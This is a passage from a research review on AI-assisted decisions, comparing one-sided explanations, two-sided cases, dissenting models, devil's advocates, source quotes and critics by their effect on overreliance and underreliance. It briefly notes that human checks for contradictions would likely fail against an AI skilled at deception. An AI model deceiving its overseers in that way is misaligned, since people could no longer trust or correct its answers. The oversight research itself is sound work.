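Si and colleagues also asked readers to explain their verdicts, and 41.8% of the reasons concerned the relative strength of the two cases. One reader found the refutation "more logically sound", and another thought the supporting case was forced. When readers chose correctly, they had often found the correct case more thorough or noticed a factual error or bad reasoning in the other.

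Another 26.9% of the reasons were that the two cases agreed, which happens only when the model fails to argue for the false side. Newer models such as GPT-5 may fail this way less often, so some of the 21-point gain may be specific to GPT-3.5.

Similarly, when readers of one-sided explanations correctly rejected a wrong one, 40.7% of their reasons were that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

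Readers who rejected a correct explanation most often relied on their own knowledge or a guess (46.4%). One of them wrongly believed a claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

Readers remained too confident in their mistakes. People who had some form of help reported an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong. People who read both cases or the one-sided explanation were less confident than people who saw passages, but they were less confident in their correct verdicts as well as their wrong ones.

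### The break-even point

The break-even point is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%. Readers do better with both cases if the AI is right less than 60% of the time, and with the one-sided explanation if it is right more often.

| AI's own accuracy | One-sided explanation | Both cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 64.5% |
| 60% | 66% | 66% |
| 78% | 76% | 69% |
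| 95% | 84% | 72% |

The 78% row matches ChatGPT's accuracy in the experiment. Its 76% is slightly higher than the 74% Si and colleagues measured, probably because each reader saw a different sample of claims. Accepting every answer would beat both formats in the last two rows.

These estimates assume that readers' accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers does not change as the AI improves, but people who learn that an AI is right 95% of the time may accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. The AI's remaining errors may also be on questions where the false side is especially easy to argue for, and readers of both cases would then be right on those questions less than 56% of the time.

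Given the spread between readers, the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The disadvantage of showing both cases at 78% could therefore be due to chance. The 12-point disadvantage at 95% is too large to be due to chance, if the assumption about readers holds.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Per 100 claims with an AI that is right 78% of the time, showing both cases prevents about 4.6 acceptances of a wrong answer but adds about 10.9 rejections of a right one. Showing both cases is therefore better if accepting a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to about 13 times.

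A designer could show both cases only when the AI is unsure. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be correct and the source passages when the explanation is likely to be wrong. But even an unsure AI may be right too often for both cases to help. The AI that Jain and colleagues used was right about 60% of the time where it was least confident, which is almost exactly the break-even point. If readers behaved as they did in the fact-checking experiment, showing both cases would not help even there.

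### Reading both arguments before questioning the AI

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the two cases in a setting where people could also ask the AI for its own answer. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first stated how likely they thought each option was. Half of them then read an AI-written argument for each option, after a tutorial warned them that at least one of the two arguments must be flawed. Everyone then questioned a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and gave a final probability. They spent a median of seven minutes on each question. The researchers told them that the AI was usually right, and chose each person's four questions so that its direct answer was correct on three.

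Before any help, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, and only the group without arguments did significantly worse than that. This is not good evidence that the arguments helped, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

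Reading both arguments made people move less towards the AI's answer. Their log odds for that answer rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 in the other group. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% in the other group. There was no clear sign that reading both arguments reduced the shift more when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. The AI got a quarter of the questions wrong, so if there was no loss on the rest, the overall difference of 4 points implies a gain of about 16 points on the ones it got wrong.

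Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had initially got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer when the participant questioned it. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

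The arguments also made people's probability estimates significantly less accurate. The Brier score was 0.376 for people who read both arguments and 0.329 for those who did not. These scores probably add the squared errors for both options, which doubles the usual figure. On the usual scale they would be 0.188 and 0.165, both better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

The worse score probably comes from the questions that the AI got right. Readers of both arguments chose the right option on those questions about as often as the other group, but with less confidence. Recchia and colleagues likewise point out that the other group usually deferred to the AI, and did so more confidently, and that the AI was usually right. They add that the result may not hold where the AI is less reliable.

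A shorter version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference as *Confirmation Bias* (2026). It presents this experiment as preliminary work and reports the same three accuracies (73%, 69% and 75%). It leaves out the Brier scores and the exploratory result, so the evidence for a benefit on wrong answers comes only from the longer version. The longer version names GPT-4 as the model that wrote the arguments in one place and ChatGPT 3.5 in another.

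### Other ways to help people check an answer

The main experiment in both versions of the paper tested a different kind of help, a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, with answers and reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants had about 20 minutes per question to research the answer online without using AI, and half of them also received the list.

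The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Another ten people, who did their research without any AI help, also reached 73%. Experts examined the lists for the answers that GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct because nothing they found specifically disputed it. This person might have known what to look for if they had seen a case for the other answer, but the experiment did not include one.

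Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an AI answered difficult questions better than people or the AI did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the AI had helped.

The transcripts cast doubt on that explanation. On exam questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On a reading comprehension task, conversation length had no clear relationship to accuracy.

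One possible explanation is that people answered the factual questions they already knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right on 70% of those questions and 70% of the rest. The person would be right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the time, beating the AI without evaluating any of its arguments. This advantage would shrink as the AI became more accurate on the questions people can already answer. But the transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions could also cause both longer conversations and more mistakes.

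Experiments with two-sided presentations could have the same problem. If readers already know many of the answers, high accuracy is weak evidence that they judge the arguments well. Unaided readers were right 55% of the time in the experiment with law, medicine and Lojban, and 59% of the time in the one with Wikipedia claims, which suggests that prior knowledge had only a small effect on accuracy in either.

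### Both cases with the AI's answer in view

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Every participant saw the AI's answer, including those who read both the case for it and the case against it. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

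DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations. The table shows three of the five groups, each with 25 people.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and both cases | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Showing both cases instead of a one-sided explanation reduced overreliance by 11 points and increased underreliance by 6 points. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 64% of the time, close to the 60% from the earlier experiment. With an AI that was right 78% of the time, accuracy would be 67% with the one-sided explanation and 64% with both cases.

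The agreement between the two break-even points may be luck. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the gain (about −3 to 25 points) and the loss (−6 to 19 points) both include zero.

Palod and colleagues' figures show that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw both cases than when they saw the answer alone. A summary of the AI's reasoning had the same effect, though a smaller one, with people accepting 66.0% of the right answers and 51.0% of the wrong ones. The paper nevertheless says that showing both cases was the only format to have this effect. People who read the AI's full reasoning were as accurate overall as those who read both cases.

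The opposing case was also closer to a critique than to an argument for another answer. The prompt asked for reasons why the answer "might be incorrect". In one example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the opposing case only listed mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step. A careful reader could take the lack of an actual error as a sign that the answer was right, but another reader might doubt the answer more.

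People rated 83.0% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% of the two-sided ones. Yet the model had written the one-sided explanations to defend answers that another model had already produced. A designer who chose a format by asking users what they found helpful could therefore pick the one that led people to accept more wrong answers.

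DeepSeek R1 and V3 are newer than GPT-3.5 but well behind the best current models. Carro and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found in 2026 that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. But those debates had three rounds, so each side could answer the other. Earlier, Parrish and colleagues found that single-turn debates did not help people answer reading comprehension questions.

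The loss of accuracy on right answers was 14 points in the experiment by Si and colleagues, which hid the AI's verdict, and 6 points in the one by Palod and colleagues, which showed it. Recchia and colleagues, whose participants could ask for the AI's answer, detected no loss of accuracy. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different questions, readers and models, but it suggests that hiding the verdict caused part of the 14-point loss.

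## Adding a dissenting case to a visible AI recommendation

Several designs keep the AI's recommendation on the screen and add something that opposes it. This can be evidence for the AI's second choice, the output of another model, another person's opinion, or a chatbot that plays devil's advocate.

### Explaining the top two answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. The researchers chose reviews and LSAT questions on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions.

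Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and one group saw nothing else. For the reviews, the top-one explanation highlighted the words that best supported the AI's answer, and the top-two explanation also highlighted words for the opposite answer in a different colour. For the LSAT, the explanations were short arguments for each option, written by a researcher. An adaptive version explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. For the reviews, the threshold was about 89%, which divided each set in half.

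On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people without help. Adding the top-one explanation gave 88%. No explanation clearly raised accuracy above what people achieved with the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks.

Compared with top-two explanations, top-one explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On beer reviews, people did better with the adaptive version than with top-one explanations when the AI was wrong, and better than with top-two explanations when it was right, but these effects were smaller in the other tasks. One-sided explanations usually did harm when the AI was wrong, but on book reviews people did 5% better with top-one explanations than with the AI's confidence alone, perhaps because most of its mistakes there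 were easy to spot.

The adaptive version targeted errors fairly well. Of the AI's 8 mistakes on the 50 beer reviews, 7 fell in the low-confidence half. But that half also contained 18 right answers, so the AI was still right 72% of the time when the opposing evidence appeared. That is above the break-even points of 60% and 64% from the experiments with two written cases. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but Bansal and colleagues point out that a suspicious reader still has to work out the right answer.

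A lower confidence threshold may not solve this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "top-2 assistance" on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI had answered only 46 correctly. The assistance raised people's accuracy on those 46 but did not meaningfully improve it on the other 76, where they needed help most. This may be because seeing the AI's second choice gives people no reason to doubt its first. Both choices can also be wrong when a question has more than two options.

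### A second model that disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) took the case against the main model's answer from a second model that had reached the opposite answer. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by crowdworkers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The main model classified about 87% of reviews correctly, and the dissenting model about 79%.

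The researchers picked 20 reviews on which the models disagreed, with the main model right about 12 and wrong about 8. They divided 178 people into four groups. All saw the main model's prediction, and three groups also saw highlighted words:

- words supporting the prediction
- the same words, followed by the other model's prediction and the words supporting that
- words for and against the prediction, both from the main model

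The dissenting model significantly reduced overreliance compared with both the supporting words alone and the main model's own evidence for and against. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If accuracy was exactly equal, underreliance must have risen by two percentage points for every three that overreliance fell, because there were 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones.

Another 45 people judged the reviews without AI. People who saw the dissenting model agreed with the main model about as much as this group did, so the dissent seems to have largely cancelled the AI's influence. Losing that influence didn't reduce accuracy on these 20 reviews, because the model was right 60% of the time and people alone were right 61% of the time. It would reduce accuracy a lot on the full set, where the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people at most 62%.

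People may have changed their minds because they learned that a second model disagreed, rather than because they saw opposing words. Participants who saw evidence for and against from one model also had opposing words, but they weren't told that another model disagreed, and they relied on wrong predictions more than those who saw both models. Some participants with both models reported following whichever one had more highlighting, which has little to do with the quality of its case.

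### Disagreement without an argument

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested disagreement presented without reasons. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was correct on 15 of them. Some also saw another crowdworker's verdict. In the first of three experiments, with 428 participants, these verdicts agreed with the AI 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

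With the most agreeable crowdworkers, second opinions reduced overreliance by 12.0 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.1. These effects cancel out when the AI is right 66% of the time. A bare verdict therefore produced nearly the same trade-off as full written cases did in the earlier experiments. Some of the benefit of an opposing case may come from people learning that the answer is disputed, whatever the case contains.

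When one of these crowdworkers disagreed with the AI, participants' odds of accepting the AI's answer were about 70% lower than with no second opinion, whether the AI was right or wrong. The value of a disagreement therefore depended on whether the AI was wrong. The most agreeable crowdworkers disagreed with the AI on about 5 of the 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about 2 of those. The least agreeable disagreed on 14, but the AI was right about 10 of those.

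In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the main AI's recommendation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same lack of selectivity in an experiment that divided an AI's advice by type of input, so that the parts could agree or disagree. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told good advice from bad. For each additional percentage point of right advice that people followed, they also followed about 0.9 points more wrong advice. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

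Dissent can help against a false consensus. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from panels of three or five AIs deferred most when the panel was unanimous. A single dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to conform.

### Devil's advocates in group decisions

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not the position is right. *Beyond Recommender* found the same trade-off when one person worked with an AI in this role, with lower overreliance but higher underreliance at both levels of AI performance.

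In a group, the advocate can also respond to what people say. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had 350 people in 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat and voted. The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior crimes out of the AI's training data. The AI was right about only 37.5% of the test cases involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

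GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions, opposing either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. The static versions posted three short criticisms and nothing more. The interactive versions checked each message and replied only if the writer was defending the position they opposed.

Only the interactive advocate against the AI significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or roughly 6 or 7 percentage points. The researchers made several comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. The gain came mostly from the kinds of defendants the AI had been trained on, and no version of the advocate significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. The researchers gave the interactive advocate the AI's prediction but no information about how the AI was trained,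 so it had no particular basis for singling out the cases where the AI was weakest.

Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. The chatbot sometimes repeated itself or demanded facts that nobody had, and some groups began to ignore or mock it.

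The advocate can have social benefits that accuracy does not measure. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested one in groups with unequal power. A junior member felt less isolated because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the discussion was worth the energy if the decision came out the same.

### Why a contrast with the user's choice is different

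A display can present two options without including a case against the AI's recommendation. One contrastive explanation that Buçinca and colleagues tested was about Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI recommended Pilates. The reason given for Pilates was that it does more for flexibility, although resistance training may build more muscle.

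When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time both with this contrast and with an ordinary one-sided explanation. The contrast is an argument against the alternative they probably had in mind, so it can lead them to reject that alternative even when it is right. A case against the AI would instead give them a reason to doubt its recommendation.

The experiment's design made errors even harder to catch. On 4 of the 14 problems, the researchers had the AI recommend the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose. The explanation contrasted that exercise with the next most likely mistake and never mentioned the right answer, which was one of the other five exercises on the menu. Across all the groups with AI help, people were right 14% of the time on these problems, compared with 29% for people without AI.

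Another group chose an exercise before the AI explained why its own choice was better. Making people commit to an answer first had reduced overreliance in earlier research, but overreliance in this group was 59%. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at the person's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of committing first. A fairer test of dissent would use the same layout to explain why someone might reject the AI's choice, and would include problems where the alternative is right.

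### When dissent should appear

People seem to discount a disputed answer by about the same amount whether it is right or wrong, so it matters a great deal when the dissent appears. A good trigger for dissent challenges many wrong answers and few right ones. The table gives estimates of how well three triggers do this. The figures for requests cover only people who asked for dissent at least once, in the group with the most agreeable crowdworkers.

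| Trigger | Right answers per wrong answer, whole set | Right answers per wrong answer, when triggered | Share of AI errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence is low (Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 88% |
| Another model disagrees (Reingold and colleagues) | 7.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 28% to 40% |
| The reader asks (Lu and colleagues) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 51% |

The middle row comes from computer tests in which Reingold and colleagues trained new second models on the hotel reviews. The main model was wrong about 38 of 320 reviews. A second model that was not specially trained to disagree with the main model did so on about 28 reviews, and the main model was wrong about 11 to 15 of those.

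Dissent raises accuracy only if the drop in overreliance, divided by the rise in underreliance, exceeds the ratio in the third column (or the second, if dissent always appears). In the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, overreliance fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points, respectively, for each point that underreliance rose. If readers responded the same way to these triggers, dissent would lower accuracy when it always appeared, lower it slightly with the confidence threshold, and raise it or leave it about the same when another model disagreed.

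Showing a dissenting case with every recommendation gives users an argument against every AI error, but also against every right answer, and the cases take time to read. With an AI as accurate as the one for beer reviews, this makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Showing the dissenting case only when the AI's confidence is low spares most right answers from challenge, but it also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchallenged. Readers may trust those mistakes more, because they learn that no dissent means the AI is sure. The confidence threshold should be low enough that answers below it are right less than about 60% of the time, and the designer needs past results to set it.

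Disagreement from another model was the most selective trigger, but it missed at least 60% of the errors, since models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Training the second model to disagree more often makes its disagreement a weaker sign of error. When Reingold and colleagues did this, the second model disagreed on 17% of reviews instead of 9%, but the share of those on which the main model was wrong fell from about half to a quarter. They also showed that, for most individual reviews, brief retraining can produce a model that disagrees with the main one, so dissent produced this way is not evidence that the main model's answer is wrong.

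When a second opinion appears only on request, readers have to suspect an error before they ask, and they are not good at it. In the third experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 336 people, only 34% to 39% of those who could request a second opinion ever did. In the group with the most agreeable crowdworkers, those who made requests did so for 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 47% of its right ones. Across everyone who had the option, underreliance rose significantly, while the fall in overreliance was not significant.

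Among the 31 people in that group who asked at least once, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. But these people chose to ask, and the researchers could match them only on characteristics such as age, education and score on a short reasoning test. People who seek a second opinion may also be more careful in ways that this matching misses. A request button is easy to add alongside an automatic trigger, but these results don't justify relying on the button alone.

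## Arguments compared with source evidence

Most of the AI-written arguments in these experiments drew on source passages that readers never saw. A designer could instead show readers the passages, or quotations from them. This gives people more to work through, but a model that only copies text cannot add false details.

### Accuracy and time

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, one group read the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that ChatGPT had used, averaging nearly 1,900 words per claim, with keywords highlighted and no verdict. They were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while readers of the one-sided explanation were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minute. Another group read both the paragraphs and a one-sided explanation that cited them. They took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than the groups that had only one or the other.

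The usefulness of passages depends heavily on the search that finds them. Every group that had help was less accurate on claims for which the search had missed some of the necessary evidence, and accuracy fell especially sharply in the two groups that read passages. People also misread the passages. One reader noticed only a couple of Bee Gees tours in them but still accepted the false claim that the band had toured eleven times.

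Jain and colleagues used much shorter extracts. Their AI split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for support and contradictions, copied useful quotes of a couple of sentences each, explained what the quotes implied, and gave a verdict. A program checked that every quote matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran ten conditions with about 72 people in each. Raters in one condition had no help, and those in the others saw different parts of the AI's output. All raters could also research online themselves.

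On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time, and raters who saw the search results and the selected quotes were right 73.3% of the time. Search results alone made almost no difference (68.7%), so the selection of quotes seems to have mattered. The quotes raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Search results with selected quotes were the only one of the nine forms of assistance that significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.023), but the improvement would not remain significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

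Raters relied too much on the AI's verdict when it came with apparent support, either a confidence score or the quotes and reasoning. On the sentences the AI got wrong, these raters did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight trivia questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. They always saw an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Compared with an answer alone, links raised participants' accuracy by 6 percentage points when the AI was right and by 10 when it was wrong. An explanation raised it by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 5 when it was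 wrong.

All three experiments also show what happened when people had an explanation as well as the sources:

| Source evidence | AI right: evidence only | AI right: with explanation | AI wrong: evidence only | AI wrong: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | 79% | 87% | 54% | 43% |
| Search results and quotes (Jain and colleagues) | 79% | 86% | 64% | about 45% |
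| Links (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | 73% | 80% | 32% | 23% |

The 45% is estimated from that group's overall accuracy (69.8%). In each experiment, people who saw the explanation were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the first two rows, the explanation also revealed the AI's verdict, so the verdict may have caused much of the change. In the last row, everyone already knew the AI's answer, so the change suggests that the explanation itself had some effect.

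Source evidence also compares well with written cases for and against the AI's answer. When Si and colleagues replaced the one-sided explanation with passages, accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by 8 when it was right. On these figures, passages improve overall accuracy if the AI is right less than 70% of the time. The threshold is 75% for links in place of an explanation, and 60% and 64% in the two experiments with cases for and against. Sources may therefore still be better than a one-sided explanation at levels of AI accuracy where opposing cases are already worse. These estimates are rough, since the 8-point loss with passages could be due to chance and the experiments used different tasks. People also took two and a half times as long with passages as with an explanation.

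### Whether readers open the evidence

Source evidence can help only people who look at it, and many don't. In the experiment with links, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to click. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers that came without sources, so links can also affect people who never open them. The links in this experiment were real and mostly led to accurate pages, but people might trust invented links just as much.

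In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, four of which the AI had got wrong. Participants could click to open two short extracts of evidence for each claim on the same page as the verdict. Most participants (64%) opened both extracts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 51.8%.

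Explanations seem to have replaced some reading of the evidence. Participants without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those with one. Yet the explanations did not significantly increase overreliance. Across all groups, people accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence helped people resist misleading explanations. The experiment can't confirm this, because every group had the evidence. The task also made wrong verdicts easier to avoid, because participants who doubted the AI's verdict could choose to do more research and did not have to work out the right answer.

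*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the study, adds that people followed the AI in 50% of the decisions where they reported using the evidence, compared with 64% of the others. These figures combine the AI's right and wrong verdicts, so they do not show that the evidence helped people tell the two apart. People who trusted the AI less also used the evidence more, and they may have rejected more verdicts even without it.

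### Sending uncertain cases to people with evidence

A designer can save reading time by giving people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues had their AI check each sentence up to 50 times and defined its confidence as the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. If confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise, people decided by majority vote.

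This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 15%, to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and unaided people on 71.3%, so using the people's answers raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. People who had search results and quotes were right on 84.5% of the 280, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Their improvement of 24 percentage points over the AI on 15% of the sentences adds about 3.5 points overall.

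The quotes probably account for less of that improvement than these figures suggest. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while many of the people with quotes had already taken part in earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues tested both groups at the same time in a later round, overall accuracy was 90.3% when the uncertain sentences went to unaided people and 90.5% when they went to people with quotes. Practice could therefore explain most of the apparent gain from the quotes. The evidence for using people on the uncertain cases is stronger, although the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may slightly inflate the result.

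By the later round, unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, probably because people had become better at finding evidence online. If so, the AI's quotes gave them little they could not find themselves. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. People who judge sentences well on their own can lose more accuracy by deferring to an AI that is often wrong.

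Jain and colleagues also tried paying people a bonus for accuracy. With the bonus, the quotes did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 72.4% with them and 68.9% without. The bonus also did not reduce overreliance on the AI's verdict and reasoning, whereas larger rewards did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The results may differ because a factual error is harder to find than a maze route that passes through a wall.

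### Evidence for each side

None of these experiments tested a display that showed only quotes, sorted by whether they supported or contradicted a claim, with no argument. Jain and colleagues' display could include both kinds of quotes, since their AI searched for contradictions as well as support, but it did not label them.

The one two-sided condition, called "AI Debate", showed raters two complete AI outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each had its own search results, quotes and reasoning. Raters who saw this display were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters and significantly less often than raters who saw only search results and quotes. The display did not cause overreliance, but it didn't help when the AI's own verdict was right.

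These raters also had quotes, so the text around the quotes may have caused the problem. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides. The result therefore counts more against long opposing explanations than against showing evidence for each side.

A better two-sided display might begin each side's argument with a few short quotes and add as little prose as possible. If ChatGPT had needed to quote a source for each rank it gave Joe Torre, it would probably have found no quote for the false side. Some debate protocols check quotations automatically for this reason.

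Facts can help readers even when the argument around them is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one explanation supported the answer that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People who read one of those three were right 30% of the time, compared with 17% for people who read a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. Because there were only three such explanations, differences between the questions could account for this gap. Most people accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, so including the relevant facts does not guarantee that readers will use them.

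Readers may still need some explanation alongside a quote. If the refuting paragraph about Neptune had quoted a real passage on proposed missions, a reader might still have needed an explanation that a proposed mission is not a visit. Readers also need to know where a quote comes from. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability instead.

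An experiment could separate the effects of quotes, sorting and prose by showing the same quotes to three groups. The first would see them in a single list, the second would see them sorted by side, and the third would see them sorted by side with a short argument for each side. Comparing these groups with an unaided group that had the same amount of practice would show whether any of the displays helped.

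Word-for-word checks of quotes miss misleading selection, just as checks of individual statements do. Warren and colleagues used the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a social media post that quoted part of a real author's text but left out the author's point that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. An automatic check would have approved the partial quote. The omitted point would have been missing from a list of quotes chosen to support the claim, but it would belong in a model's list of evidence against the claim.

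## An answer shown with a critique of its flaws

A critique shows the reader where to look in the answer itself, rather than in a source, as a quote does. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer, so critiques suit summaries and computer programs, which have many acceptable versions and no obvious opposite. The critic can also report that it found nothing wrong.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The critic, another language model, quoted this check and warned that a folder with a similar name would get past it. A reader can confirm this without knowing how to write a better program, since "/safedir2/notes.txt" begins with "/safedir" but is in a different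 folder.

### Early critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

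In the main experiment, people listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model. Other people had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and had recorded the flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. They took about as long either way.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the flaws that readers reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% without help. Readers with help reported more valid flaws per summary (0.96 instead of 0.62), but these figures imply that they also reported more invalid ones (about 0.39 instead of 0.23).

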